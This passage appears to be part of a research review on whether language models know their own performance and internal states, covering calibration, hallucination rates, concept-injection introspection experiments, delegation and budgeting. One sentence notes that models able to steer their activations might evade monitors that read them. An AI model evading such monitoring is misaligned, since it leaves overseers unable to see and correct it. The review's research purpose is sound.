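Cash and colleagues conclude that people learn about their own performance from doing a task and that language models largely don't. The table supports this for ChatGPT and Gemini, but the contrast with people is weaker than the conclusion suggests. People clearly improved only on the sketches. On trivia they became so pessimistic that they estimated a score below what guessing would give. Claude Haiku improved on both of its tests and Claude Sonnet on one. Repeated runs of one chatbot also resemble each other much more than different people do, so 100 runs are not equivalent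 to 100 participants. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

The chatbots' sensitivity was at least as good as people's in 24 of 28 comparisons. The trivia results also show how much calibration and sensitivity can differ. Gemini had the worst calibration of any group, but its confidence in individual answers had an AUROC of 0.62. The people's AUROC was 0.50, so their confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

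#### Rising certainty in debates

Unlike trivia tests, Prasad and Nguyen's test for overconfidence doesn't require known answers. It relies on the fact that two opponents can't both be likely to win. They had ten language models hold 60 debates on policy questions, with three speeches per side. After each speech, both models privately estimated their own chance of winning, from 0 to 100. Whatever the models' strengths, the two numbers should add up to about 100, for an average of about 50.

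The models' average confidence that they would win was 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident of winning. When models debated copies of themselves, which should be even contests, average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Telling them that their chance of winning was exactly 50% brought the opening average down to 50.0%, but the average still rose to 57.1%.

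The prompt asked models to think of these numbers as bets in dollars, and the size of a bet isn't the same as a probability. However, when models were told the odds, their opening numbers averaged 50, which suggests that they treated the number as a probability. People are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters who gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average. The increase after hearing the other side is harder to justify. Perhaps each new speech adds text in favour of the model's own side, and the model then treats its own arguments as evidence.

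#### Long reasoning

Longer reasoning might make models' self-assessment worse if it raises their confidence in wrong answers. *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (Sha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 17 models from five series. As Liu and colleagues summarise the results, long reasoning improved performance but made models worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones also reduced this ability, and in some series the smallest reasoning model was better at it than larger ones.

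The experiments tested only digit manipulation, so the trade-off may not apply to other work. Other researchers, cited by Moran and Whiting, found that the longer models reasoned before giving their confidence, the more accurate it was. Both findings could be true, because reasoning about whether an answer is right may help, while a long argument for a wrong answer may make it look as good as a right one.

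### How often models guess

Users may care more about whether a model admits that it doesn't know than about percentages. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* measures this with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The original set had 6,000 questions in six broad subject areas, which an AI agent generated from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell even though the models had not got worse. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical, so leaked answers probably aren't inflating the results much.

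Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, it reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

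These figures give wrong answers as a share of the questions a model either got wrong or declined, which can differ greatly from the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%, but only a quarter of its answers are wrong. If another model gets 10 right, gets 9 wrong and declines 81, its rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%, but nearly half of its answers are wrong.

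Artificial Analysis also publishes an index from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining to answer. The index is in effect the percentage of answers that are right minus the percentage that are wrong, so the two imaginary models would score 40 and 1. A model that knows enough can do well on the index while guessing a lot. Before the October revision, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, one point behind the leader. Those figures imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%, a hallucination rate of over 70%. A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate at the time, 1%.

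A low rate therefore shows caution but not necessarily self-knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect zero. A model with self-knowledge would decline the questions it would have got wrong and answer the ones it would have got right. The rate can't show whether a model does this, because a declined question leaves no answer to mark. Testers could find out by asking each question twice, once with the option of declining and once without. Still, the gap between 4% and 59% is large enough to matter to users, who will see many more made-up facts from one model than from another with similar knowledge.

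### Whether confidence only measures difficulty

A model could have a good AUROC just by basing its confidence on how hard each question looks, without using any information about itself, much as a model can learn to say "I don't know" to obscure questions. The M-ratio doesn't remove this problem, because it measures how informative the model's confidence is, not where that information came from.

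The study by Cash and colleagues shows some sign of this. On the sketches, people and ChatGPT tended to be confident about the same words (a correlation of 0.88) and accurate on the same words (0.87). Their confidence may have reflected how recognisable each drawing was.

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked models about difficulty more directly. In *Beyond Confidence*, 12 models attempted 38 kinds of task and then rated their confidence, effort, ability and several other things from 1 to 10. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Choosing the best rating for each model raised AUROC by about 7 to 10 percentage points on average. This is useful for catching errors, but a high effort rating may just mean that the question was hard.

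#### Comparing models on the same question

Moran and Whiting designed a study to separate self-knowledge from question difficulty. They asked 20 models to say, yes or no, whether they could answer each of several hundred to a thousand questions on six benchmarks before attempting it. The benchmarks covered general facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. The researchers then compared the models in pairs to see whether a model that said it could answer a question was more likely to get it right than one that said it couldn't. Both models faced the same question, so its difficulty can't explain a difference between them.

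Moran and Whiting found only a very weak correlation between whether AI models said they were right and whether they were. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the correlation averaged 0.037 on general facts and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even this small effect mostly reflected some models being better overall. If one model always says it is wrong and always is, while another usually says it is right and usually is, their combined results will show a positive correlation even if neither can tell which of its answers are right. When the researchers compared only models with similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every benchmark except one set of mathematics problems.

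On that set, the average was 0.072, and the effect came from pairs in which one model had been trained to reason and the other hadn't. The reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, which they define here as assessing an ability without using it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that recall and reasoning need different tests, because it may become clear whether a model can solve a reasoning problem only as it works on it.

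This is a strict standard. A student who says "I can do this" after working through a problem has given a reliable answer, and a user might not care if a model reaches its answer the same way. But if the model has to complete the whole task before it can forecast whether it will succeed, the forecast saves no time and is only as accurate as the model's judgement of its own solution.

Moran and Whiting also tested whether a model could predict its own success better than other models could. They picked a typical model for each benchmark (two for general facts), asked it about each question 20 times, and used the share of yeses to predict whether it would succeed. They compared this with a prediction from the average of all 20 models' single answers. The group's average predicted better in six of seven cases and about equally well in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on general facts, the AUROC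 was 0.62 from its own answers and 0.75 from the group's.

On three of the six benchmarks, a simple statistical program predicted success better than the models' own yes-or-no verdicts. The program used features of the question and of the model's reasoning, including words like "maybe" and "wait". The comparison is a little unfair, because the program learned from examples marked right or wrong and the models didn't, but it suggests that a model can produce signs of doubt without using them in its verdict.

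The study is strong evidence against one kind of self-knowledge, the ability of a model to predict its own success in particular before it starts work. It is weaker evidence about confidence after an answer, when a model can examine its own work. Yes-or-no answers also hide small differences in confidence that a percentage might reveal. A sense of difficulty that models share is still useful, because it can help a user decide which answers to check. But it is a poor basis for choosing between two similar models, or for trusting a model with unusual knowledge, such as one trained on a hospital's private records.

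#### Other designs

Park and colleagues trained small models to state more accurately whether they knew the answer to trivia questions. The improvement carried over to school science questions that weren't part of the training. The models therefore hadn't only memorised which trivia they knew, but they might have learned a better general sense of which questions are difficult, rather than of what they themselves know. A more decisive test would be to teach a model some facts that other models lack, and see whether its confidence rises on questions about those facts but not on equally obscure ones.

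Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests models without asking how confident they are. The experiments give models tasks in which knowing their own abilities would help, as researchers do with animals, and measure whether they use that knowledge. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasing signs of this ability. One of the two abilities tested, anticipating what answer they would give, is less open to the difficulty objection, because how hard a question is doesn't determine which answer a particular model will choose. But an answer may be easy to anticipate because most models would give it, so this test also needs a comparison with predictions by other models. Two separate questions are whether models decide well when to answer, delegate or ask for help, and whether they can detect a concept that researchers have planted in their internal activity.

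#### The Kaggle competition

The metacognition track of Google DeepMind's Kaggle competition was meant to fill gaps like these. It offered $10,000 to each of the two best entries, with results due on 1 June 2026. Even a winning test would need private questions and a representative sample of adults to be usable for the profiles that Burnell and colleagues propose. Cash and colleagues compared chatbots with people, but their volunteers were a convenience sample of Americans recruited online.

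Even a test that met both conditions could have the difficulty problem. If people also judge their chances mainly by how hard a question looks, a model could match the median adult by doing the same, and its percentile would not show whether it had any knowledge of itself. Testers would need to include questions that some of the systems being compared get right and others get wrong, and check whether each system's confidence predicts its own results better than it predicts the others'.

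## Whether AI systems can observe their own internal states

Besides rating their confidence, models will describe their reasoning, motives and even feelings. These descriptions may have no connection to anything inside the model. Much of their training text is about what people think and feel, so models can describe an inner life without drawing on their own internal states.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from Anthropic's research on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 correctly, using several internal mechanisms at once, including one for sums near 92. When asked how it had done the sum, it listed steps it hadn't taken. Asked to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down, the same model correctly described the steps it had used. But this correct description is weak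 evidence that the model observed its own steps, because a model that always recited the textbook method would be right whenever it used that method.

### What would count as introspection

Introspection means reporting an internal state by accessing that state rather than inferring it from outward behaviour or general knowledge. To demonstrate introspection, researchers need evidence that the report depends causally on the state and that an outside observer with the same information would identify the state less accurately.

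In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires a model's introspective report to be accurate and to change if the state it describes changes. A model that calls itself a neural network only because its developers trained it to say so is accurate but fails the second requirement. The state's causal influence on the report must also run inside the model, so a report doesn't count if the model infers its state by reading its own earlier output.

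Lindsey also requires that the model internally register the fact about its state before reporting it, which is harder to test. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" just because that word has become likely. The answer is true, but nothing in the model registered the state before it produced the word.

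Philosophers use the term privileged access for the advantage you have over other people in knowing your own mind. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or from what you say. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) describes a case where a model seemed to have this advantage but didn't. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could write a sentence and then identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more or less random. Siyuan Song and colleagues then found that a model usually reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same text guessed the temperature just as well.

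### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) included the outside observer in their experiment. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second letter of the word it would write next. If the model would write "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers ran the original prompt separately to check its prediction.

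Before special training, models did little better at predicting their own behaviour than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o had the same advantage in self-prediction: it predicted itself 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted it 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap.

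In a second experiment, the researchers trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating memorised facts about itself.

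The ability was narrow. Models couldn't predict the length of their own responses or whether a film review they wrote would be favourable. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by internally working out "Fuji" and then taking the second letter. This would explain why it fails on a whole film review, which is too long to work out before it gives the first word of its answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but point out that it doesn't require the model to represent its own thinking. A person who is asked how they would answer a riddle can solve it silently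 and report the answer without observing how they solved it.

The comparison with another model is also open to some doubt. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that one model may predict itself better than a second model does just because the two differ in training or design. Lindsey reports that Song and colleagues found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, with no extra advantage for predicting themselves. So Binder and colleagues' result is evidence that a trained model can know things about its own short answers that a quite different model can't easily learn from examples, but it isn't good evidence that the model observes its own states.

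### Explaining a choice

*Worth the Weight* tested how accurately 436 people and several chatbots could report what drove their choices. They chose between homes that differed in six features, then stated how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers compared these statements with the weights implied by the choices, so someone who said that size mattered most but kept choosing small, cheap homes would score badly. GPT-4o's statements were less accurate than people's, but those of three newer models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were at least as accurate as people's.

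This is encouraging for users, but it is weak evidence of introspection. A model's training data includes a great deal about what people want in a home. If the model chooses as people typically do and reports the weights people typically give, its reports will match its choices even without it observing its own decision process.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. As Singh and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers invented 100 people and gave each random weights for five features of a product, such as a condo or a refrigerator. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices that followed these weights, but never showed them the weights. In a fresh conversation, the weights that the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with those they were actually using. Versions without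 the training did no better than chance. After further training in accurate reporting, the correlation rose to about 0.75, even for products that this training hadn't covered.

Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, and their criticism mostly doesn't undermine it. General knowledge can't explain the result, and the models couldn't see their earlier choices. But training on the choices may also have stored a fact such as "this person cares a lot about price", which the model could later retrieve like any other fact. In Burnell and colleagues' terms, that would be metacognitive knowledge rather than monitoring.

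### Feedback on activations

When a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Ji-An and colleagues tested whether models could report their own activations, using a method adapted from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their brain activity and learn to change it.

Researchers gave models sentences describing moral and immoral acts and recorded the activations. They then chose a "direction", a weighted sum of the activations, and labelled each sentence 1 or 0 depending on whether its sum was high or low. They showed the model many labelled sentences in a prompt and asked it to label a new one. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and rose fastest when the direction corresponded to the difference between moral and immoral sentences. It was also well above chance for some directions with no obvious meaning. The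 researchers concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own activations.

However, the activations depend on the sentence, so someone who sees only the sentence may be able to guess the label. In the first of two checks for this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before choosing the direction, so that the direction no longer matched any meaning in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. The result isn't decisive, because Ji-An and colleagues had claimed only that models can report some directions, and an arbitrary one may not be among them.

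In a second, more damaging check, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the directions that had no obvious meaning. The classifier received only the numbers that represent the words before the network's layers process them, yet it matched or beat the model's own accuracy. The task therefore doesn't require privileged access, and success on it isn't evidence of introspection.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same weakness. It tested whether models could report how strong a remembered fact was, such as that Paris is the capital of France, relative to a claim in the prompt that the capital is Rome. Llama 3 70B chose the right label out of three 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues' classifier was right 50% of the time, although it was given only the words "France" and "Rome" from the prompt.

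#### Changing activations on purpose

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to shift their activations towards a given label. This is easy if the model can write its own sentence, since it only has to write a moral one. When the researchers dictated the sentence, the effect was much smaller but didn't disappear. Aoki and colleagues object that the model may still have been preparing to write a moral sentence of its own, which would show up in its activations.

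In their own version, the researchers have the model repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, they give it a score from 0 to 100, calculated from its activations by a rule they don't reveal to it. In some sessions the score rewards activations typical of positive sentences, and in others those typical of negative ones. If the model can steer its activations, they should become increasingly different between the two kinds of session.

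Across four models, three sets of sentences and several layers, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, and all the effects were small. More than half of the significant results came from the test of positive and negative sentiment. These may have arisen simply because a conversation full of high scores is itself more positive than one full of low scores. Aoki and colleagues note that failing their test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. If models did acquire it, they might be able to evade monitoring systems that read their activations.

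### Planting a concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, changed a model's activations directly. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations that followed the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activations as it read the question and answered. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought and only then name the right concept.

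Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best layer and strength of injection. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

This design is much stronger than that of the feedback experiments. The text is the same with and without the injection, so an outside reader can't use it to tell whether a concept was injected. The model also can't work out the answer from its own output, because it says yes before it mentions the concept. To check whether injections simply make "yes" more likely, Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no, and found that injections did not increase wrong answers.

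But when Lindsey gave the model no hint and just asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection. The model also embellished its reports, in one case comparing the injected thought to a light switched on in a dark room full of tools, and the experiment cannot show whether such details correspond to anything.

In another experiment, Lindsey put a random word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. If Lindsey had added the "bread" pattern to the activations before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word, sometimes with an invented reason. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the transcript.

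#### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts and two large open-weight models. One of them, Qwen3, claimed to detect a thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time.

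The model's wrong answers did not resemble the injected concept. If it could read the concept, its mistakes should have been close, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is. It sometimes guesses correctly because injecting a concept makes the model more likely to mention it. They compare this to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour.

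Even the apparent detection of injected thoughts is partly spurious. At many layers, Qwen3 was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the best layers, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. But at the best layers it claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it said yes to any control question, so some of the effect remains.

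Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish a change to their activations from an odd prompt. In one added condition, called "gaslight", the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but the researchers injected nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought here too. This mistake is understandable if the only other option is to report that nothing happened, since the prompt did try to plant an idea. But the models still failed when they had a separate option for a manipulated prompt. Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

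These criticisms don't overturn Lindsey's basic finding that some models respond to a change in their activations that nobody could detect from the text. But the response may mean only that something is unusual, and there is little evidence that untrained models can tell what has changed or where the change came from. The Claude models might do better, but Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on them because only Anthropic can alter their activations.

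### Monitoring a state or only reacting to it

Singh and colleagues also argue that no test of this kind could establish introspection in the strong sense, however well a model performs. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever activations grew too large. It would detect many injections without representing them as facts about its own processing. To rule out something equally simple in a language model, researchers would have to examine the mechanism that produces the report. This is far easier for them than for psychologists studying people, because they can inspect every number in the network.

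*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) argues that models have more introspective ability than they show by default. It cites an experiment by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa in which a model with a little extra training detected up to 95.5% of concept injections, with no false alarms, and identified 71.2% of concepts that weren't in the training. Singh and colleagues reply that the training may have created a detector for this one task instead of revealing a general ability.

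*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but isn't universal or reliable. The experiments described here all used models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at explaining its choices, which suggests that the scores could soon be out of date. The objections to the tests would still apply, because a better model can also be better at guessing a label from a sentence.

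None of these experiments shows whether a model is conscious, and both Lindsey and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) decline to draw conclusions about experience. They also do not firmly establish the kind of self-monitoring that higher-order theories of consciousness require.

Singh and colleagues suggest that better evidence of self-monitoring would be an internal signal of abnormal processing that responds to many kinds of abnormality, not just to the large numbers that an injection produces. The model would also use the signal, for example by lowering its confidence or changing what it does next.

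## Acting on self-assessment, and whether general intelligence requires it

A sign of doubt is useful only if something acts on it. Researchers have tested whether models hand over questions they would get wrong, turn down work they would fail at, and give up on problems they can't solve. Models do some of this, but sometimes so badly that a simple rule in the harness does it better. How much these failures matter for AGI depends on whether a system could be generally intelligent without being able to act on its self-assessments.

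### Answering or delegating

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* describes Ackerman's Delegate Game, in which a model can answer each of a series of hard questions or pass it to a teammate. The aim is for the two to get as many right answers as possible. The prompt includes an invented earlier round that shows how often the teammate is right.

Suppose the model would get 60 of 100 questions right, and the teammate has a 60% chance of getting any given question right. If either answers every question, the team scores about 60. If the model gives the teammate exactly the 40 questions it would get wrong, the teammate gets about 24 of them right and the team scores about 84.

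Only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made its team better than the stronger partner alone. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on a set of science questions and 8.6 on a set of factual ones. In most cases the team did substantially worse than the stronger partner would have alone.

Ackerman also measured how closely the decisions followed each model's own ability. A model that assesses itself accurately should keep the questions it got right by itself in an earlier test and delegate the rest. After allowing for visible clues to difficulty, such as topic and length, the highest correlation between a model's decisions and its earlier results was 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets, where 1 is a perfect match. The models' uncertainty in the earlier test, calculated from their token probabilities, predicted their decisions better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. So many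 models did act partly on their uncertainty, but it was a poor guide to their mistakes.

These controls may miss other signs of difficulty, a problem that Moran and Whiting avoided by comparing models on the same question.

The models also misused the clues they had. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numeric answers, although they did better than average on those. Some were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had been right every time. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering the questions themselves, GPT-5 most of all, and Ackerman suspects that this came from post-training. A model with a strong tendency to answer could have quite good information about its limits and still do badly at the game.

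### Taking on work that may fail

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine contracts in a row, each to write a short Python program. A success earned a dollar, a failure lost one, and declining cost nothing. The researchers chose contracts that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do, so accepting all or none of them would earn nothing on average. Before deciding, the model estimated its chance of success. If it accepted, it did the work and learned the result, which stayed in its context for the later contracts.

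Over 512 such sequences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to be more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet had not become better at telling which contracts it could do, but it could still earn more by being selective. For example, suppose a model can do 50 of 100 contracts and ranks them only slightly better than chance. If it accepts all 100, it makes nothing. If it accepts the 50 it is most confident about and can do 30 of those, it makes $10. With perfect self-knowledge, it would make $50.

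Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after repeated failures, but their decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. A model that puts its chance of success at 70% should expect to make 40 cents on a contract, so it is right to accept. If the true chance is 50%, it will make nothing on average. Monitoring was therefore a bigger problem than control in this experiment. The difference from the Delegate Game might be due to the prompt, which asked for a probability before the decision, because a model can use a number it has written down like any other text.

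Longer tasks could give a model more evidence about whether it will succeed. Barkan and his co-authors asked ten models to fix faults in real software, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and to estimate their chance of success after each call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to complete, which was useful, but it also rose slowly on the ones they failed. An agent like this is unlikely to stop and ask for help when it is stuck.

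Reasoning models did no better than others here. However, several Sonnet models judged their work much more accurately when prompted to look back at it after submitting it. A harness could supply that prompt after each submission. Asking models to rate effort and ability instead of confidence can also help. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that these ratings had an advantage over confidence ratings, including when models gave them before a task.

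A large limitation of the contract experiment is that the researchers switched off extended reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved a short task before judging whether it could. The results therefore cover only quick judgements, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Dividing effort among problems

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each exam had a single limit on reasoning tokens, so tokens spent on one question were unavailable for the others. The models could see every question and its point value from the start and could work in any order. A good candidate would look for questions that offered many points for little work, and would abandon one that was going badly.

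The models mostly began at the top of the page and worked down. The table gives average results. A correlation of −1 would mean that models always spent less on later questions, and 0 would mean that their spending was unrelated to the feature.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of effort with position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Correlation of effort with points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
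| Correlation of effort with difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Questions seriously attempted (five smaller models) | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Score compared with an equal split of tokens | +2.6 points | about even | −5.0 points |

Harder questions got more tokens, but this tendency weakened as the exam got longer and tokens ran short. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that models keep working on a hard question once they start it, rather than deciding in advance which questions deserve more work. In ten-question exams with random point values, models spent about a third of their tokens on questions that the same model had failed even when given each one alone with a very large token limit.

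The two strongest models, both versions of DeepSeek-V4, did well when the easiest questions came first and carried the most points, because answering in order was then close to the best strategy. When the hard, low-value questions came first, the models still mostly answered in order and lost 16 to 19 points. Telling models to plan helped them reach more questions but didn't make them favour the valuable ones.

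The comparison with an equal split of tokens isn't quite fair, because the researchers tested the equal split by giving each question its own prompt, so the other questions couldn't distract the model. Still, an equal split uses no information about the model or the questions, and in the longest exam it beat the splits that all seven models chose for themselves.

#### Planning before starting

Al Nazi and Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, asked models to commit to a plan. They gave 20 models sets of about 30 problems in mathematics, science, programming and other expert subjects. They had already recorded which problems each model could solve and how many tokens it needed. They then set a budget of half that total and asked the model which problems it would attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens for each. The score for a plan was

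$$\eta = \frac{V - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}} ,$$

where $V$ is the number of problems the plan would solve, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average for a random order, and $V_{\text{best}}$ is the number a planner would solve with perfect knowledge of the model's abilities and costs. If a random order solves 8 problems and the best plan solves 14, a plan that solves 11 scores 0.5.

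When only the total budget was binding, the average score was 0.10. When the model's allocation for each problem was also binding, the average fell to −0.60. In the example, these scores correspond to 8.6 and 4.4 problems.

Under the stricter rule, a plan earns nothing for a problem if it allocates even one token fewer than the model originally used, although the model might have finished sooner had it known the limit. The random order has no limits on individual problems, so a negative score doesn't mean that the models would do worse than chance under the same rules.

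Al Nazi and Dipta also rescored the same plans with different token allocations. Splitting the tokens equally among the problems, which requires no self-knowledge, recovered 57% of what the models had lost under the stricter rule. Giving each problem the tokens it had actually needed, plus a 20% margin, recovered 89%, so accurate self-knowledge would have helped a good deal.

Extended reasoning helped with one kind of limit, questions that have no answer. When the researchers added science questions of this kind, the average share that ten models left out of their plans rose from 26% without extended reasoning to 47% with it.

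#### Control from inside or outside the model

In most of these experiments, the researchers choose when the model has to make a decision, by offering it a teammate or a contract or by asking it for a plan. An agent in ordinary use may not be reminded that it has a decision to make. The exams come closest to testing what models do unprompted, because the basic prompt didn't tell them to stop and reconsider. In those exams, the models mostly kept going.

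Developers can add the missing control from outside the model. *MetaCtrl* (2026) trains a separate controller to decide whether a reasoning model should continue, change direction or stop. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) instead trains the model itself to solve or skip problems, which it must take in a fixed order, under a shared budget. The difference matters when someone takes the model out of its harness or gives it work that the controller wasn't trained for.

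### Correcting mistakes

To correct itself, a model has to detect a mistake and then produce something better. Outside feedback takes care of the detection.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests how models use minimal feedback. Ackerman repeats a question from an earlier test and tells the model, truthfully or not, that its answer was wrong, without showing it that answer. The model has to work out what it would have said and then choose something else. Models often change their answers when only the wording of a prompt changes, so Ackerman compared the results with those from a control prompt that mentioned only that the earlier answer had been lost.

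Many of the newer models switched more often when told they were wrong, but even the best switched only about half as often as they should have. Some may have been choosing an implausible option or answering more erratically. Ackerman could rule out these explanations on both sets of multiple-choice questions for only three models, all from OpenAI. Those models hadn't been especially good at delegating, so anticipating an answer and judging whether it is right may be separate abilities.

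When the first answer really was wrong, nearly all the models Ackerman could check chose the right answer more often than chance. This suggests that a model often still has useful knowledge after a mistake, and that feedback as simple as "wrong" can help the model use it. Some of the improvement might have come from a second attempt alone.

The evidence is mixed on whether reflection helps a model that gets no feedback. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which prompting a model to reflect improved its reasoning, and another in which reasoning models reinforced their own errors through flawed reflection. Both results are plausible because the same model writes and reviews the answer. It can check its solution to an equation by substituting it back in, which is easier than solving the equation, but it can check a misremembered date only by trying to recall it again.

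Reviewing also has a drawback. Models worked on slightly fewer questions when Fan and colleagues added a hint that answers might need rechecking.

The difference between solving and checking also limits how far a system can improve by training on its own work. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) cites research on a "generation-verification gap", in which such training becomes less effective once a model's ability to produce answers exceeds its ability to judge them. A compiler or an answer key can help the system keep improving, but it then relies on outside judgement again.

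### Choosing what and how to learn

Liu and van der Schaar argue that an agent can keep improving across many subjects only if it directs its own learning. It would need to know its strengths and weaknesses, plan what to learn and how, and judge whether the plan worked. They call this intrinsic metacognitive learning. In most existing systems, people make these decisions in advance and build them into a fixed loop.

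They expect a fixed loop to fail in two ways. It may not suit a new subject, as when a method built around problems with known answers is applied to a subject where nobody knows the answers. The agent may also outgrow it, as an athlete outgrows beginners' drills.

Their case studies show how much of its own learning an agent can take over from people. STaR, a method from 2022, has a language model attempt problems with known answers, then trains it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. People chose the problems, the training method and the test of success. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, picks its next task according to what it can already do and saves each new skill as code. It did better than versions with outside guidance, including one that followed a curriculum designed by an expert.

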